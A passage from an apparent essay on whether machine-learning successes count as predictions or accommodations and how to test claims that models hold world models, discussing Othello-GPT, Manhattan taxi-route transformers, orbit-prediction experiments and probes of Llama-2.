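They begin with White's description of theorizing as selecting a theory from a library shelf, rather than moulding one to fit the data. Training is much like this. A network's architecture allows an enormous number of possible settings of the weights, and training selects one of them. The weights and an input then determine the output, much as a theory and some starting conditions determine a result. (In a language model, they determine the probability of each token.) Suppose a model *M* gives a correct output *y* for an input *x*. The output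 is

- an accommodation if training selected *M* to give *y* for *x*;
- a prediction if training did not select *M* to give *y* for *x*.

An incorrect output is neither predicted nor accommodated. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a correct answer to an unseen question isn't always a prediction either, because they think training selects a model for the patterns in its data, not for its answers to individual inputs. They borrow their idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if the sender describes every dot. If the dots form five evenly spaced bars, the sender can describe the bars in fewer bits, and for Dennett the pattern is real because this shorter description exists. A trained network similarly contains a description of how inputs go with outputs that is shorter than a list of every case. If an unseen input has the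 same patterns as the training inputs, training has in effect already selected the output for it.

Their main example is ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, which they trained from random starting weights to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The inputs were small patches of microscope slides that pathologists had annotated. In each run, they trained the network on up to 32,000 patches from eight of one Dutch hospital's ten slides. They tested it on the other two slides and on all 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen non-cancerous one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The average AUC over five runs was 0.98 on the first hospital's held-out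 slides and 0.94 on the second hospital's patches.

According to Pizzochero and Ratti, correct outputs for new patches from the first hospital are pure accommodations, at least in the ideal case where the hospital makes every slide the same way. These patches share all their patterns with the training patches, including the appearance of cancer and the hospital's staining. Patches from the second hospital share the appearance of cancer but not the staining, so correct outputs for them are part accommodation and part prediction. A correct output would be a pure prediction only if the input shared no patterns with the training data, and then it could be correct only by luck.

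To place outputs between these extremes, they define a prediction score. The network represents each patch as a list of 512 numbers, which they scale so that the list, treated as an arrow, has length 1. If *z(x)* is the list for a new input and *z(x⁽¹⁾)*, …, *z(x⁽ᵏ⁾)* are the lists for its *k* nearest training inputs, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x^{(j)}) \rVert .$$

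A score of 0 means the network represents the new input exactly as it represents those training inputs. A score of 1 means the arrows are at right angles, the farthest apart they can be, because none of the 512 numbers is negative.

In a small example, each input is a list of two numbers. The new input is (0.6, 0.8), and its two nearest training inputs are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The distances are √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 and √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.89. With *k* = 1, the score is 0.28/1.41, or 0.20. With *k* = 2, the average distance is 0.59 and the score is 0.42. A small *k* therefore detects whether the training data contains an input very similar to the new one, while a large *k* shows whether many training inputs are nearby. Pizzochero and Ratti consider a large *k* more natural because their criterion concerns patterns.

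At *k* = 10, the median score was 0.11 for correctly classified patches from the second hospital and 0.19 for misclassified ones. Nine in ten of the correctly classified patches scored below 0.21. Among the correct outputs, the network's confidence fell as the score rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 at *k* = 100. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the successes predictivists value most are the ones these models are least able to produce.

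Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a much larger model with 650 million parameters. Researchers at Meta had trained it on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier, much as developers train a language model on text. Pizzochero and Ratti took 300 proteins added in 2026 to Swiss-Prot, a curated database, hid 15 percent of the amino acids in each, and had ESM-2 fill the gaps. It filled 5,583 of them correctly. The full training set was too large to process, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. The median score of the correct outputs was 0.17 at *k* = 10 and 0.22 at *k* = 1,000. Using the full set could have lowered these scores by supplying closer neighbours, but could not have raised them. Most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones, so the five-year gap between the training data and the new entries does not by itself show that ESM-2's correct outputs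 were predictions.

### Whether every reliable success is an accommodation

The scale from 0 to 1 makes these scores look misleadingly low. If the 512 numbers for two patches were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the pair would score only about 0.5, because arrows with no negative components all point in broadly the same direction. Pizzochero and Ratti recommend using the score only for comparisons. New patches from the first hospital, which they use as a reference, had a median score of 0.10 at *k* = 1 and 0.18 at *k* = 1,000, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 for the second hospital. They take the similarity as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital are mostly accommodations. It may instead mean that the score is barely sensitive to whatever lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.94.

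The score measures distance after the network has processed the input. If the network has learned to ignore the stain and keep the shape of the cells, an oddly stained tumour will end up next to familiar ones and get a low score because the network generalized well. A low score therefore does not distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one that the network handled correctly by finding what it has in common with earlier cases. The link with confidence is also partly built in, because the network's last step works from the same 512 numbers. The cancerous and non-cancerous training patches form two separate groups, so an input in the gap between them is far from both and likely to be near the boundary where the output changes. In the protein test, the score uses an average over the whole protein, so every gap in a protein gets the same score, however hard it is to fill.

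The claim that models never make pure predictions follows from the definitions, so no experiment could show a model reliably making them, however well the model scored. If the input shares a pattern with the training data, the output is at least partly an accommodation, and if it shares none, a correct answer is luck.

The more general a pattern is allowed to be, the more an ordinary correct answer counts as accommodated. The rule that goods cost their price at the source plus transport describes many cases briefly, so it is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. If the model learned this rule from wool and timber prices in other towns, its answer about salt in Dunmarrow rests on a pattern that training selected. Pizzochero and Ratti would have to call that answer largely an accommodation, although it is the kind of success that someone testing for a structured world model hopes to find. The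 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with Jarrett Leplin's definition of novelty. For a result to be novel, Leplin required that one could reconstruct the reasoning that led to the theory without citing that result. Richard Healey objected that the weakest premises that imply the theory may always include the result in some form, so nothing would count as novel.

Pizzochero and Ratti anticipate the objection that, on their account, even Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight might seem to be an accommodation, because it drew on gravitational patterns in data he already had. They reply that Einstein required his theory both to fit the data and to satisfy general principles, such as the equivalence principle, according to which the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Part of what the theory implies about starlight comes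 from those principles. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the constraints on a machine-learning model, by contrast, are generic, so its output for a new input comes almost entirely from patterns in its data.

The reply works reasonably well for starlight, although Votsis cites two letters in which Einstein wrote that Mercury's orbit had helped him choose between versions of his theory. Mendeleev is a harder case, because he had no comparable principle and gallium fitted a pattern he had found among the known elements. By the criterion of shared patterns, the predictivists' favourite example of a prediction would be much closer to accommodation than to prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti could accept this, but their "accommodation" would then include successes that predictivists have always valued, and calling a model's success an accommodation would no longer be a reason to discount it.

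The contrast with Einstein also probably does not apply to all models. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) distinguishes generic networks from ones whose architecture includes constraints taken from theory. Language models have generic architectures, but their training text includes physics textbooks as well as measurements. If a model learned the equivalence principle from a sentence that states it, the principle is both a pattern in the training data and an independent constraint on the model's answers about starlight.

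Pizzochero and Ratti's practical advice still holds despite these objections. They do not think accommodation makes a model's successes worthless. In their view, confidence in a model is justified when it stays correct as its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could do well on that hospital's slides but would probably fail at the second. Someone who values prediction only as a sign of something else can accept this advice without classifying each answer as predicted or accommodated.

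They also distinguish between a new output and a new discovery. A model can find a connection that no scientific theory covers, offer a rival to an existing theory, or just be more accurate than an existing theory. An answer about the price of salt might do none of these and still be a good test.

### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers care about novelty partly because scientific realists use it to argue that the theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam argued that realism is the only view that does not make the success of science a miracle. Careful versions of this no-miracles argument count only novel successes as evidence.

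In *Bayesian "No Miracles Argument" and the Priors of Truth*, Alai defends his conditions by listing the other explanations of a theory's success that they exclude. A theorist's skill can explain why a theory fits known facts, extrapolation can explain success with similar facts, and luck can explain success with probable ones. He also credits only the part of a theory that was needed to make the prediction. Someone who believes that Zeus makes it rain whenever the barometer is low will often predict rain correctly, but this supports only the link between barometers and rain, not the belief in Zeus. Similarly, a correct price for Dunmarrow's salt supports the claim that the model has some rule linking price to distance, but it is much weaker evidence that the model represents trade in general.

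Critics object that the argument ignores how rare true hypotheses might be. If a hypothesis *H* implies a novel result *N*, then Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H \mid N) = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(N \mid \text{not } H)\,[1 - P(H)]}.$$

If *P(H)* is close enough to zero, even a startling success leaves *H* improbable. Alai answers that scientists do not choose hypotheses at random, and suggests 2 percent as a cautious starting probability. His example is Urbain Le Verrier, who predicted Neptune's position to within one degree. Alai puts the chance of a false hypothesis giving a prediction this accurate at 1/180 in each of two directions, or about 0.00003 for both. Given these figures, the successful prediction raises the probability of Le Verrier's hypothesis from 2 percent to 99.85 percent.

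The known planets all orbit close to a single plane, and Le Verrier assumed that the new one would too, so he risked very little in the second direction. Using 1/180 alone gives a probability of about 79 percent. The chance of a lucky success depends on how well an informed guesser could have done without the theory, which for a language model means how well it could have done by association.

Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues extended the no-miracles argument to AI in 2024. In the version that Pizzochero and Ratti discuss, a model that captures its subject accurately will probably succeed and one that does not will probably fail, so a successful model is probably accurate. The argument also uses the overall success rate of such models, which helps to estimate what share of them are accurate to begin with. Suppose that accurate models succeed 95 percent of the time, inaccurate ones 5 percent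 of the time, and all models together 20 percent of the time. The share of accurate models must then be (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or one in six, and a successful model is accurate with probability 0.95 × (1/6)/0.20, or about 79 percent. A sceptic about language models would dispute the 5 percent, because inaccurate models can often answer familiar questions correctly by using shortcuts.

In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend a weaker conclusion, that predictive success is evidence of "quasi-representations" inside the model. These are states that would be representations if they were also about something. Anti-realists can accept this conclusion too. Their main example is GraphCast, a global weather forecasting system.

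Pizzochero and Ratti respond with a dilemma. If "success" means novel prediction in the strict sense, machine-learning models almost never succeed, because they make no pure predictions. It is then false that an accurate model will probably succeed. If "success" means correct outputs on inputs unlike the training data, the successes are mostly accommodations. Training explains those, so they are not miraculous.

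Defenders of the no-miracles argument can reject the strict sense, for the reasons already given. The other half of the dilemma is also unconvincing. Training explains how the network got its weights, but it explains success at the second hospital only if those weights captured patterns that slides from both hospitals share. Pizzochero and Ratti say that such patterns are close to what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel mean by quasi-representations. Their explanation therefore already includes the conclusion that the no-miracles argument was meant to establish.

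Syrjänen gives a different reply to the no-miracles argument, based on competition among scientists. It develops Bas van Fraassen's suggestion that science looks successful because unsuccessful theories do not survive. Developers likewise train many versions of a model and keep those that score well. This selection could explain a high score on the tests they used to choose the model, but it explains repeated success on questions written afterwards much less well.

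### Grading a test question

A tester can grade each question by the explanations that would remain if the model got it right, without settling what prediction is. "Neighbouring" questions resemble ones in the training text, "shifted" questions change something so that the usual shortcut fails, and "remote" questions meet Alai's three conditions.

| Grade | What the tester must establish | Example | What could explain a correct answer |
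|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Nothing | The price is in a local history | Recall, association or a rule |
| Neighbouring | The answer is not in the training text | The text gives prices for the villages on either side | Averaging, association or a rule |
| Shifted | The answer is absent, and the usual shortcut gives a different one | The villages' prices are in the text, but the question adds a toll of 20 crowns at Dunmarrow's gate | A rule, perhaps a narrow one |
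| Remote | The answer is absent, improbable and unlike the data the model needed | The text gives only the quay price, the carters' charge and the length of the road, in unrelated documents | A rule that combines separate facts, or luck |

If the tester is unsure, she should give a question the lowest grade she cannot rule out. She cannot inspect the training text of most commercial models, so many questions will count as familiar until she has checked for leaks. A date after the cutoff is good evidence that the answer is absent from the training text, but similar answers may still be there. A new finding should therefore count as neighbouring until she has looked for close precedents. A distance like *S* could help her find them, preferably one calculated without the tested model's representations.

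She should also ask for answers that are hard to guess, such as a price to within five crowns, and report the results for each grade separately. A model that gets 90 percent of neighbouring questions right and 30 percent of remote ones is probably relying mostly on nearby cases. If the test has equal numbers of each, that model scores 60 percent overall, the same as one that gets 60 percent of both right.

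## Stating the world-model claim so that a test can refute it

A tester who grades a question by what could explain a correct answer needs a list of possible explanations, and "the model has a world model" is too vague to include. Almost any set of answers is compatible with that claim, because a supporter can cite good answers as evidence and attribute bad ones to an incomplete world model or confusing questions. The claim becomes testable once the tester names a domain, the structure the model is supposed to represent there, and what a model without that structure would answer.

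A world-model claim needs to specify the structure, because a world model may be more like a map or more like a simulator. Millière and Buckner minimally define a world model as a representation that mirrors the entities and relations in a system's environment and on which the system's success depends. They then describe two stronger requirements. The representation must be coherent across the whole domain, and the system must be able to use it to plan by running through possible futures before acting. A model could meet the minimal definition without meeting either of these requirements.

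### Writing the rivals down as forecasts

Suppose we claim that a language model works out the price of an imported good by adding the cost of transport to the price at the source. The rival explanations are that it copies or averages the prices of nearby places, or that it has only word associations. As before, in the training text, salt costs 60 crowns at the port, transport to Dunmarrow adds 90, and the villages on either side pay 148 and 152. Before asking the model anything, the tester writes down what each explanation implies.

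| Question | Adds carriage to source price | Copies or averages nearby prices | Associations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does salt cost in Dunmarrow? | 150 | 150 | more than 60 |
| The carters halve their charge. What does it cost now? | 105 | 150 | less than before |
| Miners in Dunmarrow sell salt at 40 crowns, and Kessry now buys it there. What does it cost in Kessry? | 130 | 60 | less than in Dunmarrow |

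The tester can distinguish the rule from averaging only with the second and third questions, no matter how often they repeat the first. An answer of 150 to the second would be direct evidence against the claim.

Models make occasional mistakes, so the forecasts should be rates. The tester might predict that a model with the rule will come within five crowns on at least 80 of 100 questions like the second, and that a model that copies will do so on fewer than 10. She should also include sums that need the same arithmetic but involve no trade, to check whether the multiplication is causing any failures. If the model gets 40 of the 100 right, both forecasts were wrong. It may have the rule for some goods and not others, or it may be doing something she did not think of, and she needs a new test to find out which.

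### Othello-GPT and the board inside it

The best-known claim of this kind concerns Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on game transcripts that listed only the squares played. They never gave the network, Othello-GPT, the rules or a view of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it has 25 million parameters and makes legal moves over 99 percent of the time.

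It also did well on games that it had not seen, so recall could not be the whole explanation. But it might have learned which moves tend to follow which without keeping track of the discs. Researchers trained probes, which are simple predictors, to predict from the network's internal activations which squares each player held, and the probes succeeded. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe's reading of a square flipped. If the network was using this internal record of the board to choose its moves, its next move should suit the altered board; otherwise, the move should stay the same. The moves changed to suit the altered board.

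Many researchers still accept this result. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as a network that learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They tested without supervision whether the networks' internal features match the board, and report up to 99 percent accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original result.

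A 2024 analysis, however, concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than one consistent method. Li and colleagues accept that a network can have both an internal board that explains part of its behaviour and brittle shortcuts that explain the rest. It is then more useful to ask how much of Othello-GPT's play depends on a board, and whether it would use the board for anything else, than to ask whether the board exists.

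### Worlds with a finite number of states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that uses only a model's outputs. The test applies to worlds that are deterministic finite automata, which have a finite number of states and rules that fix which actions each state allows and which state each action leads to.

A small example is a cart that holds up to three sacks of salt. The possible actions are "load" and "unload", and the state is the number of sacks on the cart. An empty cart allows only "load", a full one allows only "unload", and a cart with one or two sacks allows both. The model is trained only on records of these actions, which don't include the number of sacks on the cart.

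The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives a test of whether the model keeps count. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. "Load" and "load, load, unload" both leave one sack on the cart, so whatever can follow one can follow the other. If the automaton has no redundant states, histories that lead to different states must differ in some continuation. Either action can come next after "load" and after "load, load", so a one-step test cannot distinguish the two states. A two-step test can, because a cart with one sack can take two more but a cart with two cannot.

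Researchers had often judged such models by whether their next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to show that this test can mislead badly. In their version, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

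Their own measures look further ahead. For two histories, let *D* be the set of continuations that are allowed after the first but not the second. The boundary *B* contains those members of *D* that first differ at their last step. For a cart with one sack and a cart with two, "load, load" is in the boundary. "Load, load, unload" is not, because the two carts have already differed by then. Writing *W* for the true world and *m* for the model,

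$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The distinction scores are recall and precision averaged over pairs of histories that lead to different states. The compression score uses pairs that lead to the same state. These pairs have no real differences, so a pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The experimenters sampled 30 continuations for each pair, which can make the compression score too high but not too low.

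### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, based on records of real taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal turn. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time for origins and destinations not paired in its training data.

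The experimenters also tested the two original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on randomly generated ones. In another test, they sometimes replaced a network's choice with a random legal one and checked whether the rest of the trip or game was still valid.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid, no overrides | Valid, 1% overridden | Valid, 10% overridden | Valid, 50% overridden |
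|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

MIT's article about the study quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1 percent of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. The experimenters did not remove any streets from the map; they overrode some of the network's turns. Vafa's figure is close to the results for the network trained on shortest routes when they overrode 1 percent of its turns. Its accuracy was 69 percent with random replacements and 66 percent with the turns it gave the lowest probability. The article also says that detours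 made all the navigation models fail, but the network trained on random walks still completed 74 percent of its trips when the experimenters replaced three-quarters of its turns at random.

The network's success rate dropped to 69 percent, which is about what we would expect if a single override almost always ruined the trip. The shortest training routes average about 38 turns. If the test trips were similar, and each turn had a 1 percent chance of an override, about 68 percent of the trips would have had none.

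Random slips in writing down turns from a correct map do not explain the result. The experimenters drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then added random errors to correct directions, at the network's own error rate, and drew that map too. It was much closer to the real Manhattan. But the random-walk network had a poor compression score and still coped well with detours, so the scores do not all predict the same failures.

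Millière and Buckner cite this study to support the claim that Othello-GPT is just a bag of heuristics, but its Othello results support that claim only for the network trained on championship games. The other network scored almost perfectly. Championship players avoid bad legal moves, so their games contain little evidence that would help a network distinguish bad moves from illegal ones.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. For the compression test, it was given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open and judged, under each set, whether each of five further statements was possible. To pass, its answers had to match on all five statements, and they did only 21 percent of the time. The other models scored between 8 and 53 percent. This test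 had no check for random errors like the one for the maps. A model that tracked the open arrangements correctly but answered wrongly at random 16 percent of the time would also score about 21 percent. But errors at that rate would give a distinction recall of about 0.71, and GPT-4 scored 0.56, so random errors probably don't explain all of its failures.

### Looking for a single counterexample

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) simplifies the claim so that one illegal move refutes it. In the paper, a model is sound if, after every valid sequence, the continuation it would actually produce is valid. This definition needs no probability threshold and does not require the world to be a finite automaton. It is also weaker than exact recovery as Vafa and colleagues define it, where a model allows all valid sequences and no others. Theorists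 have known since 1967 that exact recovery from examples alone is impossible in general.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. They then had an opponent choose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the models was sound. An ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97 percent of attempts against this opponent, and in 67 percent against one that played random legal moves. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move only 11 percent of the time against the random opponent, so training on random games is not always better than training on human games.

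In most of the models, the board position that a probe could read from the activations had no causal role in choosing moves. Testers therefore have to repeat the intervention for each new model, even though it seemed to rule out such an unused by-product in Othello-GPT.

Soundness is easy to refute, but almost any learned system will fail at some point, so showing that a model is unsound is not very informative. Its failure rate against each kind of opponent is more informative. A tester could forecast these rates, for example by predicting that a model that tracks the board will do no worse in strange positions than in ordinary ones.

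### Testing what a model learns next

A model may follow the rules of a game perfectly and still not use them on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore test how a trained model learns another task, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when the data allow several.

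In the cart example, an experimenter gives each state a random colour, so carts with zero or two sacks might be red, and carts with one or three blue. She trains a copy of the model on a small set of histories, each labelled with the colour of the state it leads to, and has it predict the colours of other histories. She then repeats this with a fresh copy and new random colours. A model that counts sacks should always give "load" and "load, load, unload" the same colour, because both leave one sack. It should give one-sack and two-sack carts different colours in about half of the repetitions. A model that tracks only which actions are allowed next would give one-sack and two-sack carts the same colour every time, because both allow loading and unloading.

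The experimenters measured two tendencies over 100 datasets of 100 examples each:

$$\text{respecting state} = P(\text{same output} \mid \text{same state}),$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P(\text{same output} \mid \text{different states}).$$

They rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In one set of experiments, the world was a line of two to five positions, which works like the cart with an added option to stay put. The networks did well with two or three positions and worse with more. With five, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although all its next moves were legal. On Othello, a transformer with 99.9 percent legal moves scored 0.70 and 0.62.

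The Othello experiment also tested the rival hypothesis that the network represents only which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves. If the network used the full board, it should distinguish such pairs about as well as any others, and if it used only the legal moves, it should not distinguish them at all. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. Neither prediction was exactly right, so the network seems to represent more than the legal moves but less than the full board.

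### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the most discussed experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict planetary orbits had also learned something like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had described orbits accurately as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them by a law that also applied to cannonballs and tides.

The experimenters simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its *R²* was above 0.9999. (*R²* is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.) In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on the masses and on its position and velocity relative to the sun, so these make up the state. When they trained copies of the network to predict simple functions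 of this state, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

The experimenters then tried to teach the network the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, the experimenters used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to five samples of the network's predictions, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A simple method that worked from the true state recovered Newton's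 law from all five samples, so the task was possible.

The results are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to the new task. They are weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' further conclusion that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one trained network, and a search that can combine sines, exponentials and reciprocals may return a different odd formula each time it fits inaccurate predictions.

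The same study tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. The experimenters could not retrain them, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The experimenters told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers given for the 10 positions were forces. In the published example, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times. Anyone who noticed this could calculate that the missing number at (−20.28, −15.66) is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

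Most of the models' answers were poor. The formulas that fitted these answers were simpler than the transformer's but supported the same conclusion. All three models could presumably state Newton's law if asked, so the experiment tested whether they would recognize where it applied. The experiment was also small, and current models are much stronger. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the question was whether AI systems had so far progressed from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

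### A rebuttal with two rival models of the solar system

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly, with an *R²* of 0.86. A network that cannot locate the planet accurately cannot accurately calculate the force on it or its distance from the sun. In smaller experiments on simple waves, the fitted trend implies that with ten times as many bins, a network needs about 14 times as much data to learn their positions equally well.

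They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (*R²* about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, so a test of accuracy on ordinary orbits would have ranked the network that had not learned the force higher.

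Predicting a planet's orbit is a good case for written forecasts. Suppose a passing star knocks the planet onto a new path. A Newtonian network, which calculates the force from the last two positions, should be right again almost immediately. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors until most of those positions come from the new path. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

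Their evidence that the two-position networks learned the force also has a weakness. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{\text{next position} - 2 \times \text{current position} + \text{previous position}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

The last two terms in the numerator are the network's inputs, and the first is the answer it is trained to give. A network that predicts well and still holds its inputs will contain the direction and components of the force in an easily readable form, whether or not it uses them. Li and colleagues exclude similar cases from their definition of a world model by requiring that the structure not be simply readable from the input or from the output. This objection does not apply to the overall strength of the force, which the probe also read accurately. An intervention like the one on Othello-GPT would be a better test because it would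 show whether changing the represented force changes the predicted orbit.

### Small networks, partial structures and failed fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used small transformers trained on one kind of data. The taxi networks' training data contained no street names, and the orbit network's contained no physics textbooks. Their failures show that a model trained on sequences can predict accurately without the structure a person would use, so accurate predictions alone do not establish that a model has that structure. The failures are poor evidence about what a large language model has learned from trillions of words, some of which state the relevant rules. The experiments with seating puzzles and force problems did use large models, but they were small experiments, and newer models have surpassed the ones tested. A tester can use the same methods without assuming that the results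 apply to other models.

A model may also have several partial structures. Li and colleagues define a local world model as one that explains a network's behaviour only for some inputs, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. A single average score would then be misleading, because a model could track prices along roads perfectly and fail completely on rivers. The taxi study provides weak evidence of such partial structure, since the network trained on shortest routes did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets. A claim limited to simple intersections would have come closer to passing than the claim about all of Manhattan, which failed.

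The inductive bias probe may also miss structure that is already in the network, because with only 100 fine-tuning examples, the training algorithm may find some other feature that fits them. The study's own Othello results give grounds for concern. A transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it, while the pretrained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet when both learned to judge which colour had more discs on the board, the pretrained network was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. Pretraining had evidently given the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

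Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to perform better on new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But the comparison with a method that works from the true state shows only that the task can be solved when the state is given. Showing that the probe would find a structure inside a network requires a network known to contain and use that structure. The lines with two or three positions come closest to this, since the networks did well there. For the orbits, an experimenter could train a transformer to output the force along with the next position, confirm by intervention that it uses the force, and then fine-tune it in the same way. If that network also failed, the original failure would be stronger evidence about the fine-tuning than about what the network had learned.

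## Testing on entities held out of training

The experimenters in those studies could train small networks on a world they chose. Researchers testing a large language model usually can't, but they can leave a town, say Dunmarrow, out of some set of data and then ask the model about it. They call such a town a held-out entity, and they use the phrase for three different situations.

- It may be held out of a probe's training. The language model has read about Dunmarrow as usual, but the probe learned to read heights off the model's activations for other towns only. If the probe then gets Dunmarrow's height right, the model represents that height in the same format as the others. It may still have copied the figure from a local history, so the probe has made a prediction in the philosopher's sense and the model has not.
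- It may be held out of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. A model fine-tuned on prices in other towns might extend the pattern to Dunmarrow, or it might remember something from pretraining.
- It may be held out of pretraining. The model then can't recall anything about Dunmarrow, but it also knows nothing about the place, so the tester has to supply some facts and ask for others that follow from them.

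### A map read from Llama-2

The best-known evidence that language models contain maps comes from places held out only of a probe's training. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

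$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

Each row of *A* contains the activations for one place, the same row of *Y* contains its latitude and longitude, and *W* contains the probe's weights. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual places.

*R²* was 0.88 for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 for the largest (70 billion) on places held out of the probe's training data. Similar probes for the death years of historical figures reached 0.79 and 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model, though a map is not a causal model of how the world changes. They also found individual neurons that track location or date, and tested some by intervening on them.

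They noticed that a probe could succeed without any map. If the model represents only which country each place is in, the probe can supply the geography itself:

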